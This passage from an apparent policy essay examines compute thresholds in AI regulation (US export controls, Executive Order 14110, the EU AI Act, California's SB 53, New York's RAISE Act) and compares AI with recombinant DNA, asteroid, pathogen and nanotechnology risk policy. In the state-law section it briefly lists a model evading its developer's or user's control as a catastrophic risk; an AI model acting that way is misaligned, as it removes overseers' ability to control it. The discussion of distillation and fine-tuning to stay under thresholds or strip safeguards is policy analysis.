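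In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the controls were meant to restrict China's access to high-end chips "used in military applications". The rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, also mentions human rights abuses and weapons of mass destruction. The last concern is about a catastrophe, but one that a hostile state would cause on purpose. At a briefing on 13 October, BIS officials linked the controls to a recent speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Sullivan wanted the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

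The controls show that in 2022 the government could define a class of AI chips by technical performance and require a licence for them. It had a legal power, a measurable trigger and a few suppliers to supervise, and it used them for the aim it cared about. The controls did not limit what an American company could train at home, and they would have done little for an official worried about loss of control.

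The controls were also an early example of how companies respond to a numerical limit. The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded set levels of both processing speed and data transfer speed. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower data transfer that fell outside the rule. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. Sastry and colleagues note serious doubts about enforcement and a fear that the controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own advanced chips.

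### Executive Order 14110 and the dispute over thresholds

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to notify the government when they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

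Owners had to report computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

Companies did not need permission to train or release a model. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues found no publicly known model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The White House had imposed a duty aimed at systems that might not yet exist, without waiting for one to cause harm. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that officials would act only on evidence of past harm, at least by 2023 and for a measure that placed so little burden on companies.

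The best-known critic of the threshold is Sara Hooker, a computer scientist also listed as a contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation*. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) points out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. The footnote by Anderljung and colleagues gives a reason for 10^26, but it concerns the size of existing models, not the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

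Hooker also argues that compute is a poor measure of danger. Two models trained with the same amount of compute get the same treatment, even if only one was trained to refuse harmful requests. The biological model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the order's lower threshold sixfold without appearing to pose a clearly greater risk than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

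Small models also increasingly outperform large ones. Hooker's examples include Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which easily beats Falcon with 180 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates the case, because compute depends on training data as well as parameters. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Falcon took about five times as much compute, although it has over 22 times as many parameters. The weaker model still used more compute, which counts against treating compute as a measure of ability.

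Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because it is imperfectly correlated with a model's prediction errors, those errors with its abilities, and its abilities with the harm it could do. But they argue that a threshold should serve only as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer inspection. Tests of those models would then determine which safeguards they need. EU law already uses a threshold in this way for online platforms. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its risks, although reaching that number does not in itself make it dangerous.

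*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports this division of labour. It describes a model's abilities as a better guide to risk than compute, and direct risk estimates as still highly unreliable. But developers can estimate a model's compute before training it, when nobody can yet test its abilities. Casper and colleagues add that compute and cost may be the only workable criteria until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well.

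The reply works for a reporting duty, where a mistake only creates some paperwork, but it would not justify a ban on all models above 10^26 operations. Biden's order mostly kept to reporting duties. A more serious objection is that the filter might miss dangerous models, because a regulator never inspects the models it doesn't select.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is evidence about his administration's motives, but it does not show whether the order worked.

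### The European rules and the models that a threshold misses

The final AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal did not cover. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

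The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of parameters or data set size, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that they will, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. They can contest the presumption, which makes the threshold the kind of filter Heim and Koessler recommend.

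These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to withdraw it from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* reports that, for companies that follow an approved code of practice, the Commission will focus on monitoring whether they keep to it. On paper, these are the strongest powers that any of the three governments has over developers of general-purpose AI.

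A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If, for illustration, better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2025 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026. In 2026, a model with that ability would fall below the European threshold as well as the American one.

At the same time, the largest developers keep spending more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Regulators using these thresholds would have to supervise a growing number of large models, some of them unremarkable by then, while equally capable small ones went unsupervised.

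Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, combined with an index of several performance measures. This would keep the workload manageable. But a dangerous model could drop out of scope just because other companies had built larger ones, and a developer planning a training run would not know where next year's threshold would be. Heim and Koessler would have regulators revise the threshold as they learn more, for example lowering it if training becomes more efficient or raising it if the models above it turn out to be harmless.

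Some critics think thresholds make the problem worse. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that they give developers another reason to use less compute. The effect is probably minor while the duties are light. A company that can save tens of millions of dollars on a training run already has a strong reason to do so, and avoiding a report adds little. Export controls give Chinese developers a much stronger incentive to use less compute, because they can't easily buy more chips.

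Developers can also use a large model to train a small one, a method called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to stay below a threshold, along with fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model and typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. The Commission has dealt with part of the problem by also considering the larger model's compute when it decides whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

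A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company cannot find out how much compute was used to train a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Most fine-tuning uses far less. The rule spares small businesses these duties, but it also exempts anyone who uses little compute to remove a model's safeguards.

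Heim and Koessler thought that regulators should count only the compute used in the first and largest stage of training, partly because fine-tuning used so little. The AI Act also counts compute from later stages. Developers have since begun to spend far more compute on reinforcement learning after the first stage, so the Act's approach now looks better than it did in 2024.

The most serious gap in counting training compute is that it leaves out compute used after training. A model can use extra compute each time someone runs it, either by writing out long chains of reasoning before it answers or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Hooker cites estimates that such techniques can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more compute would.

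*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that using more compute at run time "threatens to break this entire approach" of setting thresholds on training compute, because a model below the threshold might then match one above it. There are limits, since a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual run-time compute might be unable to use most of it. But if the threshold included run-time compute, whether a model crossed it would depend on how each customer used the model, which a developer cannot know in advance.

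Heim and Koessler had expected the link between training compute and risk to weaken gradually. Only four months after their paper, OpenAI released o1, a model built to reason at length before answering, which uses more compute at run time. Still, run-time compute is expensive and uses the same kinds of chips as training, so a government that watches data centres can see some of it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* notes that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If new dangers appear first in such models, a compute threshold gives regulators early warning, even if smaller models gain the same abilities a year or two later.

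### Three state laws

After the federal reporting duty ended, American states adopted similar ones. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

These companies must publish a plan that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must be of a kind the law lists, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent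 danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who reveal dangers, and large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 selected models by size and cost. SB 53 also selects them by size, but it demands less of developers. It does not bar anyone from releasing a model, and it does not require outside audits or a means of shutting the model down. A crude threshold was acceptable once it led mainly to disclosure, the principle Heim and Koessler defend.

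New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar to the Californian law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature originally passed a stricter version, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois has followed with its own law, SB 315.

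These laws depend heavily on what companies choose to say about themselves. A state can compare a company's conduct with its published plan, and an employee can report a violation, but no California inspector tests a model before release. The way to check compliance is still the weakest of the test's five parts.

### Whether the instruments or the concern came first

Most of the components existed before 2023. Sastry and colleagues name Tim Hwang as one of the first to point out, in 2018, that compute mattered for governing AI. OpenAI researchers published the formula for training compute in January 2020, in a paper on how language models improve with size. A few months later, the company disclosed the compute it had used for GPT-3. The Defense Production Act had been law since 1950.

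Nobody turned these components into a rule until concern had risen. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, and in May the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July, and Biden issued his order in October. EU governments were already discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, but negotiators did not agree on the 10^25 threshold until December 2023.

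Choosing a compute threshold required little new knowledge. If 10^26 operations was suitable in 2023 because it exceeded the training compute of every model so far, an official in 2020 could have chosen 10^24, about three times the training compute of GPT-3, for the same reason. Governments could therefore have set a trigger for a reporting duty before 2023, which counts against the claim that they lacked a policy instrument.

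A compute threshold was a less obvious idea in 2020 than it seems now. Some of the largest training runs had produced programs that played board games and video games, so a threshold would have covered some systems that nobody feared. Many researchers also doubted that larger language models would lead to general abilities. An official who proposed a threshold would have struggled to say what the government should ask about, since tests for dangerous abilities hardly existed.

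The order of events also doesn't show whether concern or evidence led governments to act. GPT-4 alarmed people because of what it could do, so its release both raised concern and gave officials something to test. The export controls are easier to interpret because they came before ChatGPT, when the American government was worried about China's armed forces and officials found a way to write technical limits for AI chips into existing law. For catastrophic risk, the White House introduced reporting requirements based on compute in 2023, when there were still no finished tests to show whether a model was dangerous.

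## Other unproven risks on which governments did act

Governments have acted on other risks that had not caused harm, so a lack of past harm does not by itself explain their inaction on AI. In 1976 the American government restricted a new kind of genetic experiment that had never made anyone ill. It began to look for dangerous asteroids in the 1990s, and in 2014 it stopped funding some experiments that might have started a pandemic. In Britain, by contrast, scientists who advised the government on nanotechnology in 2004 saw no need to act against self-replicating machines.

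### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could cut a gene out of one species and splice it into a bacterium, which copied it every time it divided. The usual host for this recombinant DNA was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some researchers feared that an altered strain would escape from a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer.

Researchers themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA. In July 1974, eleven of them asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: adding genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that lacked them, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). They based their concern on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and accepted that the pause might end some worthwhile research. Many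 scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether recombinant DNA research could resume. According to the organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), they agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the safeguards matched the estimated risk, although estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". Safeguards should be strictest at the start and change as people learned more. A few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous organisms, would have to wait.

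On 23 June 1976, Donald Fredrickson, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), issued guidelines that turned these principles into rules. They set four levels of laboratory, from an ordinary open bench to a sealed facility with airlocks. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, and for some of these strains only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded most of the research, and researchers who broke the rules would lose that funding.

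The guidelines had all five parts of a usable instrument. They regulated recombinant molecules, and the safeguards depended on the source of the DNA and the type of host. The lead researcher was responsible, a committee at each institution checked the work, and Fredrickson could already attach conditions to grants.

American law normally required an environmental impact statement before an action of this kind, but Fredrickson issued the guidelines first because he thought an escape was more likely without them. The National Institutes of Health published the statement in September as *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). It called the hazards "purely speculative" and said that nobody knew of a case in which the technique had created a dangerous organism.

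They also tried to calculate a probability. For a harmful outcome in one hypothetical low-risk experiment, an organism would have to pass through eight steps, and the officials had rough figures for four of them:

- It contains foreign genes: certain.
- It escapes from the experiment: 1 in 100.
- It survives outside: 1 in 10,000.
- It settles somewhere it can multiply: 1 in a million.

Multiplying these figures gives a probability of one in a trillion. The officials knew nothing about the other four steps, such as whether the organism would make enough of a harmful protein to hurt anyone, so they treated each as certain. The result is therefore an upper limit if the other figures are right. But it applies to a single organism, and a litre of dense bacterial culture can hold about a trillion. The officials admitted that they could not assign such probabilities to many experiments, and chose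 the safeguards by judgement.

They wrote about the benefits in the same way. They called the new medicines and crops that the guidelines might delay "anticipated but speculative", so they did not hold the harms to a stricter standard of evidence than the benefits.

Compliance added little to the cost of low-risk work, but it was expensive for some laboratories. Moderate-risk work needed a safety cabinet for every three people, at about $5,000 each, and suitable ventilation cost about $200 per square foot. A maximum-security facility with two small laboratories cost around $750,000, and fewer than 30 sites in the country had the potential to qualify.

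Opponents had more success once politicians tried to go beyond the guidelines. These at first covered only NIH-funded research, and other federal agencies then applied them to research they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but companies remained exempt. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, some with heavy penalties, but none passed. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalls that scientists and their organisations appealed strongly to Congress against the bills, and that legislators lost interest during 1977 and 1978. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* puts more weight on divisions within Congress, where some members trusted scientists to regulate themselves and others deferred to local governments.

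In January 1979 NIH relaxed the guidelines and exempted many experiments, after work with *E. coli* had caused no harm. Fredrickson regretted not including a revision procedure in the original version, which left the rules almost frozen for two and a half years while the science advanced. In hindsight the danger was probably much smaller than people had feared. The precaution delayed some research, but Fredrickson still defended it because it was easy enough to reverse, and he considered uncertainty about a risk "a compelling reason for caution".

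### Asteroids

In 1989 an asteroid passed close to the Earth. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics raised the matter with the science committee of the House of Representatives, and Congress told NASA to hold a workshop on how to find such objects. NASA's report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, called the yearly chance of a large impact "extremely small" but said it was prudent to prepare because the consequences would be so catastrophic. It recommended starting with a thorough search.

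Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told the House committee that the idea had very little support outside the room when he presented the workshop's conclusions in 1993. The committee, then chaired by George Brown, kept pressing. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. In 1998 NASA committed to finding, within a decade, 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. The search's budget was only $4.1 million a year from 2006.

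Edward Weiler, a senior NASA official, told the House Science Committee in 2002 that extending the survey to smaller objects would be premature. The committee's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) nevertheless proposed a search for objects as small as 100 metres and would have authorised $20 million a year for two years. The enacted text, reproduced in Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016), set the limit at 140 metres and gave NASA 15 years to find 90% of objects that size or larger.

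The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* found that the administration never asked for new funds to meet the goal and Congress never provided them. In *Testimony of Scott Pace, Hearing on Near-Earth Objects*, Pace (2007) argued for NASA that an object of 140 metres hits the Earth about once every 5,000 years, so a delay of five to ten years carried "little additional risk". At that rate, the chance of an impact during a ten-year delay is about 1 in 500, and many impacts would be in the ocean or on empty land. Pace also told Congress that NASA could not put a new survey ahead of its existing missions. He expected the current programme to find only 14% of the dangerous objects by the end of 2020. NASA later spent more, but it had still found fewer than half by then.

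Because the frequency of impacts was known, officials could appraise a survey in the ordinary way, as a NASA team did in 2003 using what NASA called a "cost/benefit methodology". Having a reliable probability gave NASA a respectable reason to wait rather than making the government act faster. An official worried about AI could not have used that reason, because nobody could show that a ten-year delay in acting on AI was safe.

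### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to learn which mutations would make it spread more easily, so that health officials could watch for them. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later.

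In May 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani published an estimate of the danger in *PLOS Medicine*. Past records suggested that each high-security laboratory had about a 0.2% chance per year of infecting one of its own staff. For ten laboratories working for ten years, the chance of at least one infection is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 18%

They put the chance that such an infection would spread widely at 10% or more, which gives about a 2% chance of a major outbreak from the whole programme. Fouchier later published an estimate for his own laboratory that was millions of times lower than his critics' figures. He thought its extra precautions made the historical infection rate irrelevant.

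Accidents unrelated to these experiments made the critics more persuasive that summer. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency disclosed that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. In July Lipsitch and others formed the Cambridge Working Group and called for a halt until someone had assessed the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that existing safety rules were adequate and that the research was important for public health.

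On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible between mammals through the air. It asked researchers who were already funded to pause such work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

To get the missing evidence, NIH then gave a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, a contract worth about $1.1 million to study the risks and benefits. The final report, in 2016, ran to more than 1,000 pages. Gryphon's analysts did not think the data could support reliable absolute probabilities. They mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones to see which changes would make a laboratory accident worse, and they assessed the benefits qualitatively. A federal advisory board used the study to conclude that only a small share of the experiments needed extra oversight.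 In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a pre-funding review of the riskiest proposals.

Officials restricted the research before they commissioned the risk assessment. The assessment never produced the number that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would need, but officials still used it to narrow the restriction. This sequence is close to what advocates of process regulation want for AI. However, the White House could impose the pause only because it was paying for the experiments, so a privately funded laboratory could have continued.

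### Self-replicating nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could build copies of themselves from ordinary matter. If one escaped, its copies might consume living things faster than anyone could stop them, an outcome known as "grey goo". In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, urged scientists to give up this research. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley thought such machines were impossible.

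In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies*, a study requested by the British government. *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* dealt with grey goo, the scenario in which self-replicating nanoscale machines multiply out of control, mainly in an annex. The two academies had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in building them among mainstream scientists or companies. They recommended no restriction on them.

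The two academies treated nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into sunscreens and other products, differently. Evidence of harm was thin here too and came partly from comparisons with asbestos and air pollution. The academies still wanted regulators to treat substances in nanoparticle form as new chemicals, factories to handle them as if they were hazardous, and everyone to avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible until more was known. They were therefore willing to recommend precautions on weak evidence, but nanoparticles, unlike self-replicating machines, were physical substances that could be tested and regulated by amending chemical laws.

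The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, had drafted safety guidelines that were a policy instrument of a sort. They cited the NIH rules on recombinant DNA as a precedent and included an instruction to developers not to build machines that could replicate in the open environment. Adopting the guidelines would have cost almost nothing, but there were no developers to follow them. Shortly before the academies published their report, Drexler had co-written a paper in which he argued that useful nanotechnology did not need free-living replicators and that nobody was likely to make one by accident.

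The US Congress did slightly more, ordering a study of responsible nanotechnology development in December 2003 that was to consider self-replicating machines. Congress was probably right to do nothing further, because nobody has come close to building such a machine in the two decades since.

### Comparing the cases with AI

| Risk | Quantified probability | Available instrument | Cost of acting | Organised opposition | What government did |
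|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1979 | No, half the steps were unknown | Conditions on research grants | Moderate: new equipment and delayed experiments | Weak against guidelines, strong against a law | Issued guidelines, passed no law |
| Asteroids, 1990–2007 | Yes, from craters and sky surveys | Paying for telescope surveys | Low: $4.1 million a year | None, but NASA preferred other missions | Funded one survey, ordered a larger one without funding it |
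| Pathogen experiments, 2014–2017 | Disputed by a factor of millions | Conditions on research grants | Fairly low: 21 projects affected | Strong, from researchers in the field | Paused funding, then reviewed proposals |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology, 2004 | No | None with anything to apply to | Very low | Little, though many chemists dismissed the idea | Ordered studies |
| AI before 2023 | Only expert opinion, with survey medians of 2–10% | Monitoring and research grants, but no usable licence | Low for monitoring, possibly very high for restrictions | Some, though few people proposed restrictions | Wrote strategies, did a little monitoring and research |

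None of three factors, quantified probability, organised opposition or cost, explains why governments acted on some of these risks and not others. Fredrickson and the officials who wrote security rules after 2001 acted without a probability estimate, while NASA cited one when it declined to expand its survey. The White House paused the pathogen experiments over the objections of leading researchers. Governments made no rule against self-replicating machines, although hardly anyone had a stake in defending them and a rule would have been the cheapest measure in the table.

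The single factor that best explains whether governments acted is whether officials already had an instrument that reached the people creating the risk or, for asteroids, the people who could look for them. In all three cases of action, that instrument was public money. This factor also explains why, in the recombinant DNA case, conditions on grants were easier to impose than a general law. The danger and the evidence were the same for both, but Fredrickson could attach conditions to grants on his own authority, while a law needed a majority in Congress, and the debate gave opponents time to organise.

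AI was harder to restrict through grant conditions than recombinant DNA research had been. In 1976 NIH funded most recombinant DNA research, so its guidelines covered most of the danger even though companies were exempt. The American government could likewise have required safety precautions from AI researchers who took its grants, but by 2020 this would not have covered the most capable models, which companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind trained mainly with private money.

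The same factor does not explain why governments did so little AI monitoring, which would have cost Britain far less than NASA was spending on asteroids in 2007. A legislative committee kept asking for the asteroid survey for more than a decade, but no such committee did this for AI monitoring.

### Whether the cases are comparable

One objection is that recombinant DNA researchers asked for restraint themselves. Their request was persuasive because they understood the experiments and had something to lose. It also meant that Fredrickson did not have to defend the warning against the whole profession. AI researchers met at Asilomar in January 2017 and agreed on 23 principles, one of which was that catastrophic risks should be met with planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact. The principles did not include a request to postpone any experiment. An official in 2018 therefore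 had general statements of concern from AI researchers, but no equivalent of the 1974 letter, which listed the work that should stop.

This difference is important, but it changes the claim about evidence more than it supports it. The biologists had no record of harm either, so expert judgement persuaded officials. If that was enough in 1976, the lack of recorded accidents was less of an obstacle for AI than experts' disagreement or the absence of a specific request from them. The pathogen case suggests that experts did not need to agree, since the White House acted even though researchers had publicly split into two camps.

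The objection about asteroids is stronger. Their frequency can be measured, so the survey is not evidence that officials would act on a risk inferred only from argument. None of the pathogen experiments had caused an outbreak, but laboratory accidents were common, and many scientists believe that the 1977 influenza pandemic began with a virus from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Even the recombinant DNA case had a partial precedent. NIH's impact statement cites 36 outbreaks that began in laboratories between 1925 and 1975 and infected more than 1,000 people with known diseases. Those outbreaks showed that germs escape from laboratories, but not that gene splicing could create a dangerous germ.

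Recombinant DNA is therefore the only fairly clear counterexample to the claim that governments never act without evidence of past harm. One counterexample is enough to disprove that claim, but not to establish how often governments act without such evidence.

Four cases also cannot establish that governments acted because they had a suitable instrument. The three cases of action are well known partly because governments acted, and there may be many forgotten warnings on which officials did nothing despite having a suitable instrument. If each of the table's four factors could only be present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and four cases can show at most four of them. Specialist opinion, among other explanations, could explain the difference equally well, since most specialists accepted that altered bacteria, asteroids and modified viruses could do harm, while many thought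 self-replicating machines impossible.

A policy instrument may also be available because people who wanted to act developed it. NIH had long been able to attach conditions to grants, but scientists and officials spent more than a year drafting rules for recombinant DNA. If they had been less worried, a historian might now conclude that the government had no workable instrument in that case.

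## How much ideology explains

Whether officials look for a policy instrument usually depends on whether they want to act on the risk. The ideological explanation is mainly a claim about what officials wanted. Its evidence is that many of them believed that innovation should come first, that their countries were in a race against rivals, or that no government could prevent an AI future.

### What officials believed about innovation and rivals

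The innovation-first position rests on a serious argument that regulators who want to avoid blame will restrict too much. People blame regulators when a product causes visible harm, but when a rule keeps a useful product off the market, the people it would have helped never find out. Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, concluded in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear. In later testimony to a House subcommittee, he warned that European regulation and American state laws would together squeeze AI companies and undercut efforts to "stay ahead of China".

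This approach suits harms that a government can correct afterwards, but not mass death. Officials could follow it and still believe that AI could be dangerous, if they assumed that it would go wrong gradually, as most earlier technologies had.

According to the argument about rivals, China will build dangerous AI whatever the United States does, so an American licence would hardly lower the chance of a catastrophe and might lose the country its lead. In a break-even calculation, the licence would then have a very large cost and reduce the risk by almost nothing. An official who accepted a high estimate of the danger could therefore still oppose it.

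Belief in a race with China is a good explanation for opposing a long pause in AI development but a poor one for opposing a duty to report tests. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the House committee on competition with China, wrote that China's best AI is generally considered about seven months behind America's. On that figure, a year's pause could lose America its lead, but reporting tests that a company has already done would take almost no time.

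*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished talk of a race from an actual race and warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. It also accepted that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI. An official who worried about China was therefore responding to real changes, even if the response was mistaken.

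The language has since become stronger. At the opening of a House hearing in June 2025, a speaker said "We are in a new Cold War," with AI as the strategic technology at its centre (US Congress, 2025). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes much of this to technology companies, which have promoted the idea in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. The article draws on a paper that its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it is not fully independent of the 2018 work. If the article is right, ideology and lobbying are hard to separate, because officials may have sincerely believed something that companies had a financial interest in spreading.

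Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, found a similar story in the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They looked for recurring themes in plans, speeches and reports from 2017 to 2021. Governments described AI as an unstoppable revolution and said that a country that fell behind would lose wealth and security. A German strategy warned that in this phase of change "the fast beat the slow". The governments then said that the outcome was uncertain, so the nation needed leaders to steer it. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is inconsistent, because leaders cannot do much to steer an unstoppable technology.

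A minister who believes the future of AI is inevitable can prepare for AI, speed it up or soften its effects, but will not consider whether companies should build a particular kind of AI at all. This belief could have kept governments from considering restrictions without anyone arguing against them.

Bareis and Katzenbach were not trying to explain the neglect of catastrophic risk. They even give the "always imminent" arrival of general AI as an example of a myth, meaning a story whose influence does not depend on whether it is true. They also did not test whether governments that used this language more went on to regulate less.

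Another study of the same period fits the ideological explanation less well. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues analysed 49 policy documents on AI from the EU and the United States, published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, consultancies, think tanks and civil-society groups. Many of the writers blamed AI's problems partly on the dominance of a few large companies. They wanted the state to promote AI and to make sure someone reduced its risks, so they did not favour leaving the industry alone. But Ulnicane and colleagues found the documents vague about how to keep vested interests from capturing the process. A government that both promotes and polices an industry also has to choose between the two jobs when they conflict.

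### A growth forecast traced to its method

If officials applied one standard of evidence to everything, they should have been as wary of speculative benefits as of speculative harms. The McKinsey forecast of €6.5–12 trillion a year that the European Commission quoted is a useful test, because its source explains how analysts produced it. The source is *Disruptive Technologies* (2013), by the consultancy's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, which gives three separate ranges in dollars:

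| Technology | Estimated value per year by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Automation of knowledge work | $5.2–6.7 trillion |
| Advanced robotics | $1.7–4.5 trillion |
| Self-driving vehicles | $0.2–1.9 trillion |
| Sum | $7.1–13.1 trillion |

The three ranges add up to €6.5–12 trillion at about $1.09 to the euro, so the Commission seems to have summed them. McKinsey had cautioned against this because some of the uses overlap. It had also explained that the figures measured potential value, including gains to consumers that never appear in national income, and that it had not fully adjusted them for the probability of achieving that value.

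The largest figure, for knowledge work, depends on McKinsey's estimate that software could do the work of 110 million to 140 million full-time workers by 2025. Dividing the figure by the number of workers gives about $47,000 to $48,000 each, roughly the cost of employing one. Analysts could estimate employment costs from records, but the number of workers was a judgement about how fast a technology would improve and spread, and they had no earlier case that could settle it.

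Toby Ord's estimate of AI risk has the same weakness, since he reached it by multiplying two judgements. McKinsey had better data for part of its calculation, but an official who rejected Ord's figure because it rested on judgement should also have doubted McKinsey's.

British policy relied on a similar forecast. The 2017 review of the country's AI industry repeated an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that AI could raise annual growth from 2.5% to 3.9%, adding £630 billion to the economy by 2035. Accenture got the higher rate by modelling an economy that had already absorbed AI, so the forecast assumed that the technology would work and that companies would adopt it widely.

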